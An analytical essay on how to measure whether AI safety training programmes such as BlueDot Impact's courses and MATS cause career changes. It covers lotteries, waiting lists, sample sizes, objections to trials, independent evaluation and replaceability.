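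The team that supports the conferences welcomed the result but did not expect to change its approach. It mainly hopes that a few attendees will find a new job or collaborator, which a survey of average behaviour would probably miss. Similarly, if a reading course changes the careers of 20 people out of 342 and does nothing for the rest, the average participant's reading habits and attitudes might look the same as before. An evaluator should therefore count jobs directly.

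### Lotteries and waiting lists

In a randomised trial, an organiser allocates places by lottery among qualified applicants. With enough people, the winners and losers will be alike on average, including in traits that application forms don't measure, such as determination. The organiser needs to record the draw and then trace everyone in it, whether or not they attend. Comparing only the winners who finish with all the losers would reintroduce self-selection.

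A trial still relies on the losers to show what would have happened to the winners without the course. As with near misses, the comparison fails if losers take another course. It also fails if the organiser traces more winners than losers, which is likely when the winners know the staff and have joined an alumni network.

The organiser can promise applicants who are not selected a place in a later round. A waiting list is easier to defend than a refusal, but the comparison lasts only until those applicants start the course. BlueDot's introductory course takes as little as five days, so a wait of three months might cause little hardship. Three months is long enough to compare what people know and how many jobs they have applied for, but too short to compare careers, which can take two years to change. People may also put off other steps while they wait, which would make the course look more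 effective than it is.

The closest precedent is a trial by Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal advocacy. Its online course took about nine weeks and taught ideas from effective altruism and animal advocacy before helping participants make a career plan. The charity invited 161 of the 321 applicants at random and told the rest it could not offer them the course. It had published its analysis plan in advance.

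The charity surveyed both groups six months after they had applied. People invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans. For example, the share who had made at least a small change to their long-term plans was about 20 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Their attitudes had not shifted. The charity called the results "tentative evidence of positive effects", but people in the comparison group were less likely to answer the survey, so the respondents in the two groups may no longer have been alike. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

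The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids the problem of missing survey replies. It found the results promising but warned that this was probably too soon for most people to have carried out their plans.

When Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) advertised its next round, it claimed an "unusually strong body of evidence as online courses go" that the course helped people change plans and find relevant jobs. The comparison with other courses is fair, since very few have run a trial. But the evidence on jobs was still weak, and the advert did not mention the reanalysis.

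### Comparing two versions of a course

An organiser can also give everyone a place and randomise which version they take. BlueDot already teaches *AGI Strategy* over either five weeks or five days. It could ask applicants who are free for both to accept random assignment, then test what they know three months later.

Suppose that test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that BlueDot wants to detect a difference of five points. It would need about 140 people in each version of the course. It would need more if it assigned whole cohorts, because members of a cohort share a facilitator and their scores will be somewhat alike. With cohorts of eight and a modest correlation of 0.05 between members' scores, the number rises by 35%, to about 190 per version, which BlueDot could probably recruit.

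Both groups would have to take the same test the same length of time after finishing. If people on the short course were more likely to drop out, BlueDot would also have to test the dropouts, or the short course might look better because only its keenest participants remained. Participants who shared notes with friends on the other version would make the two versions look more alike.

A trial that compares two versions of a course avoids most of the objections about fairness and would be very useful for improving the course. However, it would give the same result whether the two versions were equally good or equally useless. It would also be impractical for studying careers, since the difference between two versions is probably much smaller than the difference between a course and no course.

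### How many people a study needs

BlueDot's 20 cases are about 6% of the 342 people offered a place in 2022. If BlueDot is right, roughly 30% of them would have been working on AI safety in 2024 without the course, compared with the 36% who were. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Those two standards give the figures 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of people needed in each group:

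(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 960.

The number changes a lot with the size of the effect and with how many people would have entered the field anyway.

| In the field without the course | In the field with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 3,800 |
| 30% | 36% | 960 |
| 30% | 42% | 250 |
| 2% | 8% | 200 |

The last two rows suggest that a smaller trial could work if the course had a larger effect or the organiser recruited people who would rarely enter the field on their own. If a fifth of the comparison group took an equivalent course, the 960 in the second row would become 1,500.

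BlueDot Impact turned away only 108 applicants in 2022. A study comparing groups of 342 and 108 would have about a 22% chance of detecting a six-point effect. Many of the 108 were also presumably weak applicants rather than people who narrowly missed a place.

Looking up the rejected applicants would still be worthwhile. If 30% of them had been working on AI safety in 2024, the difference would be six percentage points, give or take ten. That result would be compatible with the course having no effect, but would make it unlikely that the course caused more than about 55 of the 105 new careers. If the figure were only 5%, BlueDot would have far better evidence than it has now that the course mattered, though some of the gap would reflect weaker applications.

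Several recent rounds together could probably supply enough people. Judging by its running totals, BlueDot now trains about 3,000 people a year. If it accepts about half of its applicants, it receives around 6,000 applications a year, and if a fifth of those applicants are borderline, a lottery among them would reach 960 people per group in a little under two years. These figures are guesses, since BlueDot does not publish the number of applications for each round, and some applicants want to study biosecurity. A regression discontinuity study needs four times as many people as a lottery, so it would take about 7,700 applicants, or more than a year's worth.

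Smaller organisers could not run a large enough randomised trial alone. AI Safety Collab's international round in spring 2025 turned away only 60 of its 372 applicants. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested randomising about 60 borderline applicants to a large conference. With 30 people in each group, however, a study would have about an 8% chance of detecting a rise in a career outcome from 30% to 36%.

Thomas-Walters proposes pooling data across programmes, many of which take fewer than 100 people at a time. This would give a better estimate for the whole field, but an average of a 25-hour reading course and a full-time fellowship would not help a funder much in choosing between them. It would make more sense to pool data from local groups that teach BlueDot's curriculum, or from several rounds of one course. Kairos, another organisation that runs talent programmes, is building a database of participants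 and applicants who have agreed to share their information, which could make pooling easier.

Even a pooled study might find no significant effect. One commenter worried that people would then conclude that programmes don't work, when the study might have been too small to tell. The organiser can reduce this risk by publishing the range of effects consistent with the data, and by stating beforehand how large an effect would justify the cost. At £440 a student, an increase of one percentage point would mean £44,000 for each additional career. Some funders would be willing to pay that, but no feasible trial could detect such a small increase.

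### Objections to running a trial

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave the fullest case against randomising. Kidd expects AGI within a few years and thinks every MATS round matters. Selecting even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the best mentors, who volunteer, choose their own fellows and are scarcer than good applicants. Kidd also said that the fellowship's most important results, such as new organisations, usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

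Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is an argument for looking back at past applicants, because this requires no randomisation and nothing from mentors. This seems right, and it answers much of the objection about delay, since nearly five years have passed since people applied to BlueDot's 2022 course. Evaluators could start by measuring how long each person took to find a first job in AI safety, which would suit programmes like MATS that mainly aim to speed up people's careers.

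Kidd's concern about mentors hardly applies to reading courses. A facilitator leads a discussion for a couple of hours a week and does not choose the participants. If BlueDot drew lots among borderline applicants, the strongest would still get in and the average quality of a cohort would barely change.

Kidd also asked what anyone would do with the results. A commenter with experience in global health suggested that a trial might show that a programme helps people find jobs but not better ones, or that it reduces the number who go on to build powerful AI instead of making it safe. For a reading course, such findings could change how a funder divides its money between courses, career grants and fellowships. A result in 2029 might be too late to matter to someone with Kidd's forecast, but BlueDot could finish comparing past applicants within months.

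Fairness is a more serious objection to a lottery. The commenter from global health proposed a trial but admitted that it could be harsh on someone at a critical point in their career. Another commenter thought that the ranking of the best applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance would be no less fair than the current system. Applicants who lost could receive a certificate saying they had met the standard. The first commenter was not fully persuaded, because the best applicant might lose by chance.

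Missing out on a free course with a public curriculum harms an applicant much less than missing out on a fellowship. BlueDot could also admit the clearest cases outright and use the lottery only for applicants near the cutoff, some of whom would be rejected anyway. A participant at the Australian conference warned that rejection from events can make people feel unimportant and disengage. Telling applicants who lose the lottery that chance decided the outcome might soften this.

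Using old applications raises a question of consent, because people gave BlueDot their details to get a place, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters recommends that BlueDot either ask past applicants for permission or document a legal justification for using the data. He also recommends replacing names with codes and publishing nothing about individuals. If successful alumni give permission more often than disappointed applicants, the comparison will have the same self-selection bias as a survey. For future rounds, BlueDot could add a consent question to the application form, so that applicants answer it before they know the result.

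The committee behind the Melbourne conference looked for changes in 20 measures and found none that it believed, and organisers cannot know in advance that their own course would do better. This is a reason to test the programmes, although one commenter argued that they obviously work and that organisers should spend the money on improving them instead.

### Who should do the evaluation

Thomas-Walters praised AI Safety Camp for paying for an outside assessment and publishing it in full, although it has much less money than many other organisations. Kidd suspected that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise funds, and that richer organisations had less reason to. That is plausible, and it gives funders a good reason to ask for an independent assessment before they make a large grant.

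Kidd also argued that an independent study is not necessarily better than a funder's private investigation, because judging AI safety work takes specialist knowledge. Critics replied that a funder's job is to choose between grants, which is different from measuring what one programme caused. GiveWell, which recommends charities, relies on separate specialists to measure the effects of health programmes. Kidd then agreed that independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, but thought such a team would be very hard to hire.

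The shortage of experts is less of a problem for studying careers than for judging whose research is useful. An evaluator with no background in AI can draw a random sample, trace people and calculate the difference between the groups. Evaluators need specialists mainly to decide which jobs count, and the specialists could do this from job descriptions without knowing who had taken the course.

In-house studies can be honest. Fodor and Tidmarsh helped organise the conference they evaluated, and published a result the organisers had little reason to want. The animal charity ran its own trial, shared its data and reported the reanalysis that weakened its conclusion. But as one commenter pointed out, a programme could analyse its old records privately and publish only if it liked the result. BlueDot could prevent this by publishing its definition of AI safety work and its method of analysis before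 anyone looks up the applicants, and by committing to release the result.

### Jobs that someone else would have filled

Even a perfect trial would measure only what happens to the applicants. It would not show whether the runner-up for an alumnus's job would have done it just as well, a problem economists and career advisers call *replaceability*.

Competition for jobs can make even a randomised trial misleading. Imagine that 1,000 people win a lottery for places on a course and 1,000 lose, and that 300 people in each group would have found AI safety jobs without the course. The course makes the winners better at interviews, so 30 more of them get jobs that would have gone to losers. In the trial, 33% of winners and 27% of losers end up in AI safety jobs, an apparent effect of six points, but the total number of people in those jobs is still 600.

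If the runner-up takes another AI safety job that would have stayed empty, the field still gains a person, though not the one on the organiser's list. A course may also save employers time by helping them identify good candidates, or give them someone a little better than the runner-up.

In 2022 Animal Advocacy Careers tried to allow for all this by measuring impact in units, each roughly the impact of an additional top candidate taking an average job at an effective animal charity. Someone who would probably have found the job anyway, or who only just beat the next candidate, counts for much less. The charity estimated that its course had produced five units from the people it knew had found relevant paid jobs. This figure is less misleading than a count of placements, but from 2022 the charity based it on interviews with those same people, who may not know how close the next candidate came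 to being hired.

How much replaceability matters depends on whether employers are short of people. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, Dewi Erwan argued that talent is the bottleneck for AI safety. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek that suggests a narrower shortage, of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers. Żurek expects research programmes to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If both are right, a course adds more by bringing in an experienced manager than by preparing another graduate for a junior research post with hundreds of applicants.

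Employers have better evidence on this than participants do. They know how long a job stayed vacant, whether they had to advertise it twice and how good the other finalists were. 80,000 Hours has reported 15 cases in which it suggested someone an organisation was not otherwise considering and the organisation hired them. BlueDot introduces some of its graduates to hiring managers, so it could ask those managers what they would have done if the graduate had not applied.
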